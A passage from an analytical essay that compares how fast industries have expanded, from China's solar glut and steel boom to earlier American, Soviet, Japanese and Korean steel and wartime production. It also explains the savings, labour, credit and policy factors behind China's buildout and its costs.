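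Companies responded by building more factories at every step, including wafers, cells and modules, where world capacity at the end of 2021 was already at least twice demand. The IEA warned in 2022 that another polysilicon glut was possible if all the planned plants opened. China's cell output grew by about 65% in both 2022 and 2023, and its module output reached 627 GW in 2024, 86% of the world total.

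Solar manufacturing capacity at the end of 2025 was three to six times its level five years earlier, depending on the production step, according to the industry association's figures in pv magazine.

| Step | Capacity, end of 2025 | Output, 2025 | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | over 3.5 million tonnes | 1.3 million tonnes | 37% |
| Wafers | 1,500 GW | 680 GW | 45% |
| Cells | 1,400 GW | 660 GW | 47% |
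| Modules | 1,100 GW | 575 GW | 52% |

Chinese steel mills ran at 70% of capacity in 2015, their worst year. The step that once limited solar panel production now has the largest surplus, probably because plants that companies ordered during the shortage opened after it ended.

The table overstates how much useful capacity stands idle, because some of the idle lines are obsolete. In 2024, a newer cell design called TOPCon, which turns more of the sunlight into electricity, went from 30% of the market to 70%. Owners of older lines had to convert them or leave them idle. Steelmakers, by contrast, can run a blast furnace for decades without the product going out of date.

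From 2023, prices fell 62% for modules, 71% for cells, 76% for polysilicon and 83% for wafers, according to PVTime's *180-240GW in 2026! CPIA's Wang Bohua Reviews 2021-2025 PV Industry, Forecasts 2026-2030*. The industry as a whole lost money in 2025. Polysilicon output fell for the first time in twelve years, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years*, but the cutbacks helped raise its price by about a third over the year to November.

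In April 2026 the government ended the tax rebate that had made exported wafers, cells and modules cheaper for foreign buyers. The largest listed manufacturers still lost a combined total of more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the first half of the year, according to Touriño Jacobo's *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* (2026). In September officials introduced energy-use and cost-accounting standards meant to stop firms from selling below cost and to push weaker ones into mergers, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026).

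Demand is unlikely to absorb the surplus soon. The association forecast that the world would install 500 to 667 GW in 2026, and Chinese module factories alone could make 1.6 to 2.2 times that. In November the IEA found that more than 90% of major Chinese manufacturers were reporting net losses, according to *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026).

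## Earlier expansions in peace and war

China's steel output doubled every 5.7 years between 2000 and 2015. Soviet output grew at the same pace before the Second World War, and Japanese output grew faster after it, but both started from much smaller bases. The table compares crude steel output, in million tonnes, at the same number of years into each country's boom.

| Years after the start | United States (from 1880) | Soviet Union (from 1928) | Japan (from 1950) | South Korea (from 1972) | China (from 2000) |
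|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 4.8 | about 0.6 | 128.5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 9.4 | about 4 | 355.8 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 11.8 | 639 |
| 15 | 6.2 | – | 41 | 16.8 | 803.8 |
| 20 | 10.4 | – | 93 | – | – |
| End of the period | 26.5 (1910) | 18.3 (1940) | 119 (1973) | about 23 (1990) | 803.8 (2015) |

The American figures come from *Output Data for the United States* and the Soviet figures from *Output Series*, both appendices to an American study of Soviet industry (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962). The Japanese figure for 1950 is from UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, and the later Japanese figures are rounded. The South Korean figures for 1982 and 1987 are from the Economic Policy Institute, and the rest are estimates.

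### The United States, 1880 to 1910

American steel output grew 21-fold in thirty years, doubling every 6.8 years on average. It grew fastest from 1896 to 1901, doubling every 3.7 years, but 1896 was a slump year. In 1885 output was back at its 1882 level, and over the next five years it grew almost as fast, doubling every 3.8 years.

Slumps distort the largest one-year addition much more. Output rose by 10.1 million tonnes in 1909, but it had fallen by 9.5 million the year before, so steelmakers were mostly relighting furnaces they already had. The rise of 6.3 million tonnes in 1905 is a better guide to how much the industry could add, because it took output 5.2 million tonnes above the previous peak.

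Part of the growth came from steel replacing wrought iron, an older and softer material. In 1880 the United States made one tonne of steel for every three of pig iron, and by 1910 it made nearly as much steel as pig iron. Pig iron was the raw material for both steel and wrought iron, so its output is a fairer measure of how fast the whole industry grew. That output doubled only every 10.6 years. *Some Aspects of the Tariff Question*, a book on American trade policy, reports that it doubled in each decade from 1860 to 1890 and again from 1900 to 1910.

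The American steel boom looks much faster when measured from an earlier year. The United States made only 8,000 long tons of steel in 1863, according to *Steel Ingots and Castings Production for United States*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Output doubled every 4.0 years from 1863 to 1910.

### The Soviet Union, 1928 to 1940

Soviet steel output rose from 4.3 million tonnes in 1928, the year the first five-year plan began, to 18.3 million in 1940. It doubled every 5.7 years, as China's did between 2000 and 2015. In its fastest five years, from 1932 to 1937, its doubling time was 3.2 years, compared with 3.4 in China's fastest five. But the largest one-year Soviet addition, in 1936, was only 3.8 million tonnes.

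The measured speed of Soviet steel growth depends heavily on the starting date. Output in the territory that became the Soviet Union was 4.2 million tonnes in 1913 and fell to 0.2 million in 1920 after war and revolution. It did not recover until 1928, and during the recovery it doubled in less than two years. Measuring from 1920 would therefore credit the planners with rebuilding an industry that had already existed under the Tsars.

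Soviet steel output barely rose at first, from 5.8 million tonnes in 1930 to 5.9 million in 1932, while the country was building new mills. It tripled by 1937 as those mills opened, then grew only 3% over the next three years. The state supported the buildout largely by taking grain and labour from the countryside, and millions of people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933.

*Черная металлургия* ("Ferrous metallurgy"), a chapter of an official Soviet yearbook, gives the same totals for 1928, 1932, 1937 and 1940. This doesn't confirm them independently, because Western researchers had to rely on Soviet publications. The 1939 change in the country's borders alters the 1913 figure by less than 2%.

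### Japan, 1950 to 1973

Japan is the strongest rival to China's record in steel. Japan's output rose about 25-fold in 23 years, doubling every 5.0 years. Resources for the Future's *Steel Is Where You Make It in Japan* gives output of 6.5 million tonnes in 1951 and 41 million in 1965, a 6.3-fold rise in 14 years. China's output took 15 years to grow by the same multiple during its boom.

Recovery from war damage explains little of Japan's growth in steel output. Japan made almost no steel at the end of the war, and in 1950 its output was still below the wartime peak of just under 8 million tonnes. Output passed that peak in about 1953 and then doubled every 5.1 years until 1973, almost the same rate as over the whole period.

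China grew slightly faster than Japan over five years, with a doubling time of 3.4 years. Japan's shortest doubling time was 3.6 years, for 1958 to 1963, a period that began in a mild slump. For the five years from 1956 it was 3.7 years. Japan, however, kept up a high rate for much longer.

Japan's largest one-year increase in steel output was about 22 million tonnes, in 1973, roughly a quarter of China's 83 million in 2005. Per person, however, Japan's increase was larger, at about 200 kilograms compared with 64 in China.

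Steelmakers in Britain, Germany and the United States had developed near coal and iron ore, but Japan had little of either. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment notes that raw materials made up most of the cost of steel in the early twentieth century, especially in countries that imported them. Japanese companies reduced this disadvantage by building mills at deep-water ports, where large ships could unload ore and coal beside the furnaces and take away finished steel. Kawasaki Steel opened an early mill of this kind at Chiba, on Tokyo Bay, in 1953. China's coastal mills of the 2000s used the same layout.

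Building late also let Japan adopt the basic oxygen furnace early. Nakamura and Ohashi (2005), in *Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity*, call this furnace the greatest breakthrough in steel refining in the last century. It was many times faster than the open-hearth furnace it replaced, which took most of a working day to refine a batch. American companies already owned many open hearths, so they had less reason to switch. By 1965 Japan made more than half its steel in oxygen furnaces, while the United States made about a sixth.

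Japan's government guided investment without owning the steel mills. Its trade ministry controlled the foreign currency that companies needed for imported machinery and pressed them to coordinate their expansion plans. Mitsui (1955), in *The Postwar Development of Iron and Steel Industry in Japan*, describes an industry that was short of coal, had lost its price subsidies and was weakened by the break-up of its largest firms. In this account, the Korean War raised prices and exports in 1950 and gave the industry the chance to modernise.

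The contribution of the guidance is harder to settle. Elbaum, in *A Long, Contingent Path to Comparative Advantage*, argues that subsidies, import protection and military demand made an important contribution between 1900 and 1960, even though officials forecast badly, particularly on raw materials. But about 85% of the tonnes that Japan added between 1950 and 1973 came after 1960. Ohashi (2004), in *Learning by Doing, Export Subsidies, and Industry Growth*, offers another explanation for the momentum, estimating that steelmakers had a learning rate above 20%, at least as high as the usual figure for solar panels. Little of what one company learned passed to others, which weakens the common argument that subsidizing one firm also teaches its rivals.

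Japan's steelmakers expected the boom to continue. In March 1973 Nippon Steel forecast that domestic demand would reach 100 million tonnes a year by 1977, about a tonne per person (*Japanese demand for steel to reach 100 million tons per year*, Journal of Metals, 1973). The oil crisis began that autumn. Japan made 111 million tonnes in 1980, including exports, but only 99 million in 1987. By then Nippon Steel was planning to cut its capacity by 10 million tonnes.

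### South Korea, 1972 to 1990

South Korea had the shortest doubling time of the steel booms, but it started from almost nothing. Assuming it made 0.5 to 0.7 million tonnes in 1972, its output doubled every 3.3 to 3.6 years on average until 1990. Growth was much slower once the industry was larger, with output doubling every seven years as it rose from 8.6 million tonnes in 1980 to about 23 million in 1990.

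POSCO, the company that built South Korea's first large integrated steelworks, grew at a slower rate as it got larger. Its mill at Pohang, on the east coast, opened in 1973 with a capacity of 1.03 million tonnes and had reached 9.1 million by 1983, according to The Korea Times (2010). Capacity therefore doubled every 3.2 years on average. The completion of a second works at Gwangyang in 1992 brought total capacity to 20.8 million tonnes, according to POSCO. The doubling time over those nine years was 7.5 years, although the company added more tonnes a year than in the first period.

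South Korea copied much of Japan's method. POSCO built on the coast, Japanese steelmakers supplied the engineering, and Japanese reparations paid for much of the first stage. The South Korean government also gave cheap credit to heavy industry in the 1970s. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) found that subsidised firms grew faster than unsubsidised ones for 30 years after the subsidies ended.

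The Los Angeles Times' *Forging an Economic Miracle* reported a forecast of 21 million tonnes for 1990, about 2 million less than the country made.

### War production

Factories have raised output much faster in wartime, but they were usually making weapons rather than basic materials. Denain and Rivière compare the yearly multiplier for output before and after a sudden jump in demand. A multiplier of 1.25 means output grew 25% a year. The last two columns convert the multipliers into doubling times.

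| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | no growth | 5 months |
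| Small camera-guided drones, worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock multiplies an industry's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out the two extremes, synthetic rubber at 4.65 and drones at 1.2. Rubber started from near zero, and only an industry that starts out tiny can grow 4.65 times a year, or a hundredfold in three years. American tank output was already growing 2.57 times a year before the shock, so rearmament had probably begun by then and the "before" rate is hardly a peacetime one.

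American aluminium, which aircraft makers needed in large quantities, has a full yearly series against which to check this range. The table compares it with three other industries, using data that Nutter and colleagues compiled.

| Year | Aluminium (thousand tonnes) | Crude steel (million tonnes) | Cars (thousands) | Cement (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 148 | 47.9 | 2,889 | 21.3 |
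| 1940 | 187 | 60.8 | 3,717 | 22.6 |
| 1941 | 280 | 75.2 | 3,780 | 28.5 |
| 1942 | 473 | 78.1 | 223 | 31.6 |
| 1943 | 835 | 80.6 | 0.14 | 23.1 |
| 1944 | 704 | 81.3 | 0.61 | 15.7 |
| 1945 | 449 | 72.3 | 70 | 17.8 |
| 1946 | 372 | 60.4 | 2,149 | 28.4 |

Aluminium output grew 4.5-fold between 1940 and 1943, doubling every 17 months. It multiplied by an average of 1.65 a year, compared with 1.06 between 1929 and 1940, a period that spans the Depression. The acceleration, the ratio of these two multipliers, is 1.6, within Denain and Rivière's range. It is only 1.3 if measured against 1940 alone, when output was already rising 26% a year.

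Aluminium makers could not convert other factories into smelters, so most of this growth needed new plants. They managed it partly because the industry was small, producing only about a hundredth of the tonnage of steel even in 1943. Smelting took roughly 20 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so the extra output needed about 13 TWh of electricity a year, around 15% of the growth in American generation between 1940 and 1943. Aluminium output fell by more than half in three years when aircraft orders fell.

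### Converting factories and building new ones

American companies made 3.8 million cars in 1941 and 140 in 1943. The car plants had switched to trucks, tanks, aircraft parts and engines. After the war they switched back, and car output rose 31-fold, from 70,000 in 1945 to 2.1 million in 1946. Because the plants already existed, this increase doesn't show how fast the country could build car factories.

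A converted plant already has its building, power supply, railway siding, trained workers and many of its machine tools. Engineers have to replace the old product's tooling, rearrange the line and retrain the staff. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit of an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, while a new factory in the West takes two years or more. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to convert its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles. In China, where companies can build a new factory in 6 to 9 months at best, conversion saves much less time.

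If output doubles every T months and a plant takes L months to build or convert, the capacity under construction must be 2^(L/T) − 1 times the capacity already running. American fighter output doubled every 8 months in wartime. At that rate, if converting existing plants takes 8 months, companies need as much capacity under conversion as they have running. If they have to build new factories that take two years, they need about seven times their running capacity under construction.

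However, a country can convert its car plants to war production only once, and it loses the cars they would have made. Soviet factories nearly doubled tank output each year, but tractor output fell from 32,000 in 1940 to 8,000 in 1945, and railway freight car output from 31,000 to 800. Soviet steel output was a third lower at the end of the war than in 1940, because the German army had overrun many of the mills, and tank production used a larger share of that steel.

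The United States could not expand synthetic rubber production this way, because it had almost no such industry to convert. When Japan captured the rubber plantations of South-East Asia, American tyre output fell from 61.5 million in 1941 to 15.3 million in 1942, and it was still below the 1941 level in 1945. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the synthetic rubber industry took four years, even with heavy government funding. Ukraine's drone makers avoided such a delay by assembling drones in small workshops instead of purpose-built factories.

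Steel production grew far more slowly than weapons production. American steel output rose 34% between 1940 and 1944, a doubling time of 9.5 years. Most of the increase came in 1941, probably from mills that had been partly idle since the Depression. Output in 1938 was only half that of 1929. From 1941 to 1944 it grew 2.7% a year, which would double it in 26 years.

Other factories cannot be converted into blast furnaces. Building a new steelworks also takes steel, cement and labour for a year or more before it produces anything, so in a short war it leaves less for making weapons. US cement output, a rough guide to construction, peaked in 1942 and halved by 1944, which suggests that the country did most of its wartime building early and then concentrated on production. Diverting steel from civilian use was quicker. Ending car production, at about 1.5 tonnes of steel per car, released some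 5 to 6 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as steelmakers added between 1941 and 1944.

China's steel output grew much faster than America's did during the Second World War. The 83 million tonnes that China added to its annual output in 2005 exceeded everything American mills made in 1944.

### The ranking

The table lists the cases from the shortest doubling time to the longest. The last column ranks the largest one-year additions, separately for tonnes and gigawatts. The figures for American cement and cars come from the same data as those for American steel.

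| Case | Doubling time, whole period | Doubling time, fastest five years | Largest one-year addition | Rank by amount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six wartime products (Denain and Rivière) | 5 months to 2.5 years | – | – | – |
| Solar cells, China, 2000–2015 | 1.1 years | 8 months | 11.5 GW | 2nd in gigawatts |
| Aluminium, United States, 1940–1943 | 1.4 years | – | 0.36 million tonnes | 9th in tonnes |
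| Cars, United States, 1900–1915 | 1.9 years | 1.6 years | 348,000 cars | – |
| Steel, South Korea, 1972–1990 | about 3.4 years | under 2 years | about 3 million tonnes | 7th in tonnes |
| Steel, Japan, 1950–1973 | 5.0 years | 3.6 years | 22 million tonnes | 3rd in tonnes |
| Steel, Soviet Union, 1928–1940 | 5.7 years | 3.2 years | 3.8 million tonnes | 6th in tonnes |
| Steel, China, 2000–2015 | 5.7 years | 3.4 years | 83 million tonnes | 2nd in tonnes |
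| Cement, United States, 1880–1910 | 5.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.4 million tonnes | 8th in tonnes |
| Power stations, China, 2000–2015 | 6.6 years | 4.9 years | 146 GW | 1st in gigawatts |
| Steel, United States, 1880–1910 | 6.8 years | 3.7 years | 10.1 million tonnes | 5th in tonnes |
| Cement, China, 2000–2015 | 7.6 years | 5.5 years | 238 million tonnes | 1st in tonnes |
| Steel, United States, 1940–1944 | 9.5 years | – | 14.4 million tonnes | 4th in tonnes |

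China holds the record for the amount added in steel, cement and power by a wide margin, but other countries have doubled their output faster in all three. Japan's steel output doubled faster over a longer period, and American cement output also grew faster, though from only 350,000 tonnes. Electricity generation doubled every 7.3 years in China, compared with every 5.2 years in the United States between 1902 and 1917 and every 3.7 years in the Soviet Union between 1928 and 1940.

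Solar cells are the most likely exception. Between 2000 and 2015, Chinese cell output doubled faster than American car output did in the first fifteen years of the twentieth century. Both industries started tiny, but cell output also doubled faster from a larger base, every 2.6 years from 2010 to 2025 compared with every 3.4 years for cars from 1910 to 1925. Other young industries may have grown faster than either.

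China's steel expansion stands out because output doubled from such a large base. The United States passed 100 million tonnes a year in 1953 and the Soviet Union in 1967, but neither ever reached 200 million. China made 128.5 million tonnes in 2000 and doubled that within four years.

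## What set the pace in China

Between 2000 and 2015, China's steel output doubled every 5.7 years, its power station capacity every 6.6 years and its cement output every 7.6 years. The country's capital stock (its buildings, roads, machines and other lasting equipment) doubled every 6.0 years, according to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China*. The rates are similar because a capital stock consists largely of steel and concrete, so the speed of heavy industry depended first on how much the whole country invested.

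### The savings arithmetic

Capital grows by the amount a country invests, minus the amount that wears out. The growth rate is:

g = s / v − d

Here s is the savings rate, the share of output that the country invests at home instead of consuming. v is the ratio of the capital stock to yearly output, and d is the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If v stays the same, output grows at the same rate as capital.

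Bai, Hsieh and Qian (2006), in *The Return to Capital in China*, put the country's ratio of capital to annual output between 1.63 and 1.72 for 2000 to 2005, and annual depreciation at about 10.5%. China invested 35.3% of its output in 2000 and 41.5% in 2005, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Gross Domestic Product by Expenditure Approach*, and 39% on average over those six years. Out of every 100 yuan of output, then, about 17 replaced worn-out capital and another 22 enlarged a capital stock worth 166 yuan. The stock therefore grew 13% a year, a rate that doubles it in 5.7 years.

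From 2000 to 2005 China's capital stock grew 11.8% a year in FRED's data, while output grew just under 10% a year, according to the World Bank figures in StatisticsTimes' *GDP Growth of China* (2026). Output grew more slowly than capital because each new yuan of capital added less output than the average yuan already in place. Over the full fifteen years output quadrupled by official figures, doubling every 7.5 years. The academic estimates in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for China* give a doubling time of 9.2 years.

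The same formula gives the share of output a country would have to invest to double its capital in a given time, using v = 1.66 and d = 10.5%.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Share of output to invest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 183% |
| 3 years | 26% | 61% |
| 5 years | 15% | 42% |
| 15 years | 4.7% | 25% |

China invested 43% of its output between 2000 and 2018, compared with 25% in other emerging and developing countries and 22% in advanced ones, according to Yicai Global's *Is China's Investment Really That Unproductive?*. If China had invested 25%, its capital would have taken about fifteen years to double. Doubling it in one year would have required nearly two years' output, which was impossible at any savings rate.

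A shortage of savings did not hold back China's boom at its height, because the country saved even more than it invested. Gross saving rose from 35.7% of national income in 2000 to 51.8% in 2008, according to World Bank data in IndexMundi's *China*. Much of the difference between saving and investment went abroad, as China sold more to foreigners than it bought and lent them the money. Ma, Roberts and Kelly (2016) report in *A Rebalancing Chinese Economy* that this surplus grew from less than 2% of output in 2000 to 10% in 2007. If China had invested all its 2007 savings at home, the formula would give growth of about 20% a year instead of 15%.

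Finance did little to hold back individual industries. Companies spent 642 billion yuan on power stations in 2006 and 2007, about 3% of the country's investment in those years. At the average budget per tonne of the three coastal steel mills, the 80 million tonnes of steel capacity that China added in a typical year would have cost about $80 billion, also around 3% of investment in 2010. Either industry could have grown faster with a slightly larger share of investment if it had been able to sell the extra output.

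### Migrant workers

China had 277 million migrant workers in 2015, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China, or 36% of all employed people. The term covers people with a rural household registration who work outside farming. They earned an average of 3,072 yuan ($472) a month, according to China Daily's *Migrant population growth rate slows* (2016). Dim Sums (2016), a blog on the Chinese rural economy, reports that they worked 8.7 hours a day for 25.2 days a month, which puts their pay at a little over $2 an hour.

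Holz (2015), in *China's Investment Rate*, splits China's average growth of 9.8% a year from 1979 to 2013 into 4.0 points from more capital, 0.9 from more labour and 5.0 from higher productivity. The labour figure understates the role of migrants. When a farm worker moves to a steel mill, the number of people employed does not change, so the extra output counts as productivity.

Migration also kept wages down, which left companies with more profit to invest. As the government relaxed its controls on movement, cities had a larger pool of workers, and employers could hold down pay even when business was good. Ma and colleagues put labour's share of Chinese income at about 52%, compared with 75% in the United States.

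Labour became scarcer near the end of the boom. Migrants' wages rose 21% in 2011, and their monthly earnings in dollars more than doubled between 2009 and 2015. Growth in migrant employment fell from 5.4% in 2010 to 1.3% in 2015. Steel output grew fastest from 2001 to 2006, before labour became scarce, so a shortage of workers can't explain why it didn't double faster then.

### Credit, land and local officials

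Borrowing played a smaller part in the early boom than people often assume. Credit to private companies and households rose only from 106% of output in 1998 to 116% in 2008, according to Ma and colleagues, who suggest that firms paid for most of their investment from export profits.

Local governments had little money to give. *The Long Shadow of China's Fiscal Expansion* (Bai, Hsieh and Song, 2016) traces this to reforms in the 1990s. A tax reform in 1994 cut local governments' share of tax revenue from almost 80% to about half. Another law that year barred them from running deficits, and from 1997 the central government took away their influence over state banks.

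Local officials still controlled land and could still exempt favoured firms from official rules. They seized land from farmers and city residents and resold it to companies and developers, often charging factories much less than housebuilders. The exemptions mattered because the rules made it hard to start a business. In 2013 the World Bank ranked China 151st in the world for ease of doing so, below Syria and Pakistan. A private firm needed the support of a local Communist Party leader, and leaders had reason to help because economic growth improved their chances of promotion.

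These deals helped companies avoid the delays over land and permits that held up Indian steel mills. They also help explain how power companies could build so many stations illegally. How much speed the system added is hard to measure, because there is no similar China without it to compare against. The best evidence comes from power stations, where approvals roughly tripled after the central government passed the decision to the provinces. By then the country already had too many coal plants, so the same incentives were also speeding up projects it did not need.

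### The stimulus of 2008 and 2009

The global financial crisis cut China's growth from 13.9% in the last quarter of 2007 to 7.1% a year later. In November 2008 the government announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, about 11% of annual output, to be spent by the end of 2010. The largest item was 1.5 trillion for railways, roads, airports, water projects and urban power grids, followed by 1 trillion for rebuilding after the Sichuan earthquake.

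Most of the money never passed through a government budget. Local governments set up companies, gave them land, and had them borrow against it from banks and investors. Bai, Hsieh and Song estimate the extra spending by assuming that each category of spending would otherwise have kept its share of output. By this method, official budgets supplied 1.07 trillion yuan and the new companies 2.81 trillion. Transport received about 2.9 trillion, nearly three quarters of the total.

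Investment rose from 43.8% of output in 2008 to 48.3% in 2011. The capital stock grew 14.3% in 2009, its fastest rate between 2000 and 2015. Cement output had its largest one-year rise in 2010 or 2011, depending on the source. Steel's fastest growth was already over, so the stimulus prolonged the heavy industry boom but did not start it. It also hid surplus capacity for a while, because steelmakers and power companies kept expanding to meet demand that depended on borrowed money.

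The borrowing continued after the stimulus ended. In 2014 and 2015 the local companies spent about 11% of GDP a year. Only 2.4 percentage points of that went to infrastructure, and the other 8.6 to essentially commercial projects.

### Where the steel and cement went

Construction used 57% of China's steel in 2001 and 54% in 2008, according to estimates in *Sources of Chinese Demand for Resource Commodities* (2010), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper. Machinery used 15% and 18%, and cars about 6% in both years. These shares are uncertain, because the paper also calculates from China's input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the others, that construction and manufacturing bought about equal amounts of steel in 2007. The figures may differ partly because large Chinese firms often put up their own buildings, and statisticians count all of a firm's activity under its main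 business.

The mining company BHP (2024) gives a more detailed split for 2010, but its categories do not distinguish steel mills from apartment blocks. The table adds a guess at how much of each category went into factories, mines, power stations and their equipment.

| Use of steel | Share in 2010 | Part that built industry and power (assumed) | Share of all steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 42% | 20–30% | 8–13% |
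| Machinery | 20% | 50–75% | 10–15% |
| Infrastructure | 13% | 20–30% | 3–4% |
| Transport | 12% | 0–25% | 0–3% |
| Durable goods | 7% | none | 0% |
| Other | 6% | 0–50% | 0–3% |
| Total | 100% | | 21–38% |

On these assumptions, around 30% of China's steel went back into industrial and power capacity. Investment figures point to a similar share. The Lowy Institute's *China's high investment rate* puts total investment in 2015–19 at 45% of output, made up of 15% from businesses, 17% from public investment and 13% from housing. Business investment includes shops and offices, so industry's share of the total was less than a third. In South Korea's boom of 1976–80, businesses accounted for more than half of investment.

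Housing probably took between a seventh and a third of the steel. *Chinese Urban Residential Construction to 2040* (2012) estimated 14% and projected that steel use would keep growing as building quality improved. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Urban Residential Construction and Steel Demand in China* gives 31% for urban housing alone in 2019, the peak year. The estimates use different methods, so growth doesn't account for the whole gap.

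Data on cement use are poorer. A common rule of thumb splits Chinese demand in the boom years roughly equally among property, infrastructure and rural building. Factories and power projects fall partly under each category, and together they probably accounted for 10% to 20% of demand.

Power stations used very little of China's steel or cement. A coal plant contains roughly 50 tonnes of steel per megawatt, so the 92 GW of thermal plant opened in 2006 needed under 5 million tonnes, about 1% of that year's steel. Even building power stations much faster would not have strained the steel mills.

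Chinese industry used less than a third of its steel, and a smaller share of its cement, to expand. The rest became homes, offices, roads, railways, cars and appliances, none of which make more steel. Industry could therefore have doubled in much less than the five to eight years it took. But the homes and roads also created most of the demand, and without them steelmakers would have had little reason to build new mills.

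### Was building time the limit?

An industry that doubles every five years needs capacity under construction equal to 15% of its running capacity if plants take one year to build, 32% if they take two and 52% if they take three. The formula is 2^(L/T) − 1, where L is the building time and T the doubling time. The table applies it to each industry's fastest five years.

| Industry | Building time | Doubling time, fastest five years | Under construction, as share of running capacity |
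|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 1.25 years | 5.5 years | 17% |
| Power stations | 2 years | 4.9 years | 33% |
| Steel, small mills | 1.5 years (assumed) | 3.4 years | 36% |
| Steel, large coastal mills | 3.5 years | 3.4 years | 104% |
| Solar cells | 6 months | 8 months | 68% |

An industry that always has as much capacity under construction as it has running doubles in the time it takes to build a plant. At that rate, cement capacity could have doubled every fifteen months and power capacity every two years, but both took far longer. Cement plants were much quicker to build than steel mills, yet cement output grew more slowly than steel. Companies could add cement plants faster, and did so when modern kilns replaced the older types after 2005.

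Steel comes closest to an exception, but it could also rely on small private mills, which were quicker to build than the coastal ones.

Demand set the average pace over the fifteen years. Building time had more effect on when capacity arrived than on that pace. It prolonged the electricity shortage that began in 2003 and made the later surplus larger.

### Deaths, debt and forgone consumption

By official counts, almost 7,000 people died in China's coal mines in 2002, and more than 50,000 between 2001 and 2015. The true number is probably higher, since mine owners had reason to hide accidents. Yet annual deaths fell to about 600 by 2015, while coal output more than doubled. Most of the early deaths happened in small, badly ventilated mines, which the government later closed. China could have mined coal that fast with far fewer deaths.

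Air pollution killed many more people. Epidemiologists attribute about a million deaths a year in China in the early 2010s to fine particles in outdoor air, and more than a third of those to burning coal. These estimates come from models that combine measured pollution with risks from studies done mostly in cleaner countries, so they could be wrong by hundreds of thousands. Coal burned in factories and homes did more harm than coal burned in power stations, which have better filters and taller chimneys. Either a slower buildout or earlier installation of filters would have reduced the toll.

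Debt grew mainly after 2008, with credit to private companies and households rising from 116% of output to 191% by 2014. Huang, Pagano and Panizza, in *The Dark Side of the Chinese Fiscal Stimulus*, put local government debt at 5.8% of output in 2006 and 22% in 2013, and found that this borrowing crowded out investment by private manufacturers. Some of the stimulus debt was hard to repay on schedule. VoxChina's *The Financing of Local Government in China* links the stimulus loans to the later growth of shadow banking, which is lending outside ordinary banks.

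Households also helped pay for the buildout by consuming a smaller share of output. Consumption, including the government's, fell from 62.3% of output in 2000 to 48.2% in 2010. People's spending still rose quickly because output grew so fast, and Ma and colleagues argue that much of the fall in consumption's share reflects families buying and fitting out homes, which counts as investment.

Companies, for their part, were left with idle steel mills and power stations.

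### How much was wasted?

The most alarming estimate puts ineffective investment at $10.8 trillion since 1997, $6.8 trillion of it after 2009. According to Fortune (2014), the estimate is based on the investment needed for each extra unit of output and on the delivery rate, which is the share of investment that turns into finished projects. The delivery rate fell from 74–79% in the late 1990s to below 60%.

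Fast growth in investment could explain much of the fall in the delivery rate, so the fall isn't necessarily a sign of waste. Investment spending grew about 18% a year between 2000 and 2011, including price rises. If projects are finished an average of three years after they are paid for, those finished in a given year will be worth only about 60% of that year's spending, even if builders complete every one. In the late 1990s, when spending grew 6–7% a year, the same delay would have given about 83%. Fast growth can't explain why the rate stayed low after 2011, when investment growth slowed.

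The other measure, investment per extra yuan of output, did get worse, rising from 2.9 yuan in 2007 to more than 6 in 2014. Holz considers such worries largely unfounded. This ratio always jumps when growth slows, whatever the cause, and in 2011 the average Chinese worker still had only a fifth as much capital as an American one, so China would be expected to invest a great deal.

In 2006 Bai and Hsieh, with Qian, found that capital in China earned about 20% a year, more than in most other countries, and saw no evidence of too much investment overall. In 2016 Bai and Hsieh, with Song, argued that local governments were steering money to favoured firms and probably lowering the country's long-run growth. The findings are compatible because the first paper covers the years up to 2005 and the second is about the stimulus and its aftermath. Ma and colleagues, using a similar method, also found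 that returns fell after 2008.

The waste seems to have been concentrated in certain kinds of investment. Herd's *Estimating Capital Formation and Capital Stock by Economic Sector in China* (2020) found that the ratio of capital to output in business had risen only slightly in forty years, and that housing and infrastructure accounted for nearly all the recent rise in the national ratio. Brandt, Litwack and colleagues, in *China's Productivity Slowdown and Future Growth Potential* (2020), also attribute lower returns and rising debt to the shift of credit towards housing and infrastructure. Herd's average for all businesses can hide large surpluses in a few industries, such as steel and coal power. A railway or a flat may also bring benefits not counted in GDP, and Herd notes that China's statistics measure the contribution of housing very poorly. The evidence supports a fall in returns after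 2008, but not a figure as precise as $10.8 trillion.

### The property slump

Steel demand fell most sharply in housing. Urban housing used 296 million tonnes of steel in 2019 and less than half that in 2023, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. The drop of about 150 million tonnes is more than all the steel China made in 2000. By BHP's figures, buildings of all kinds fell from 42% of steel demand in 2010 to 24% in 2023, while machinery rose from 20% to 30%.

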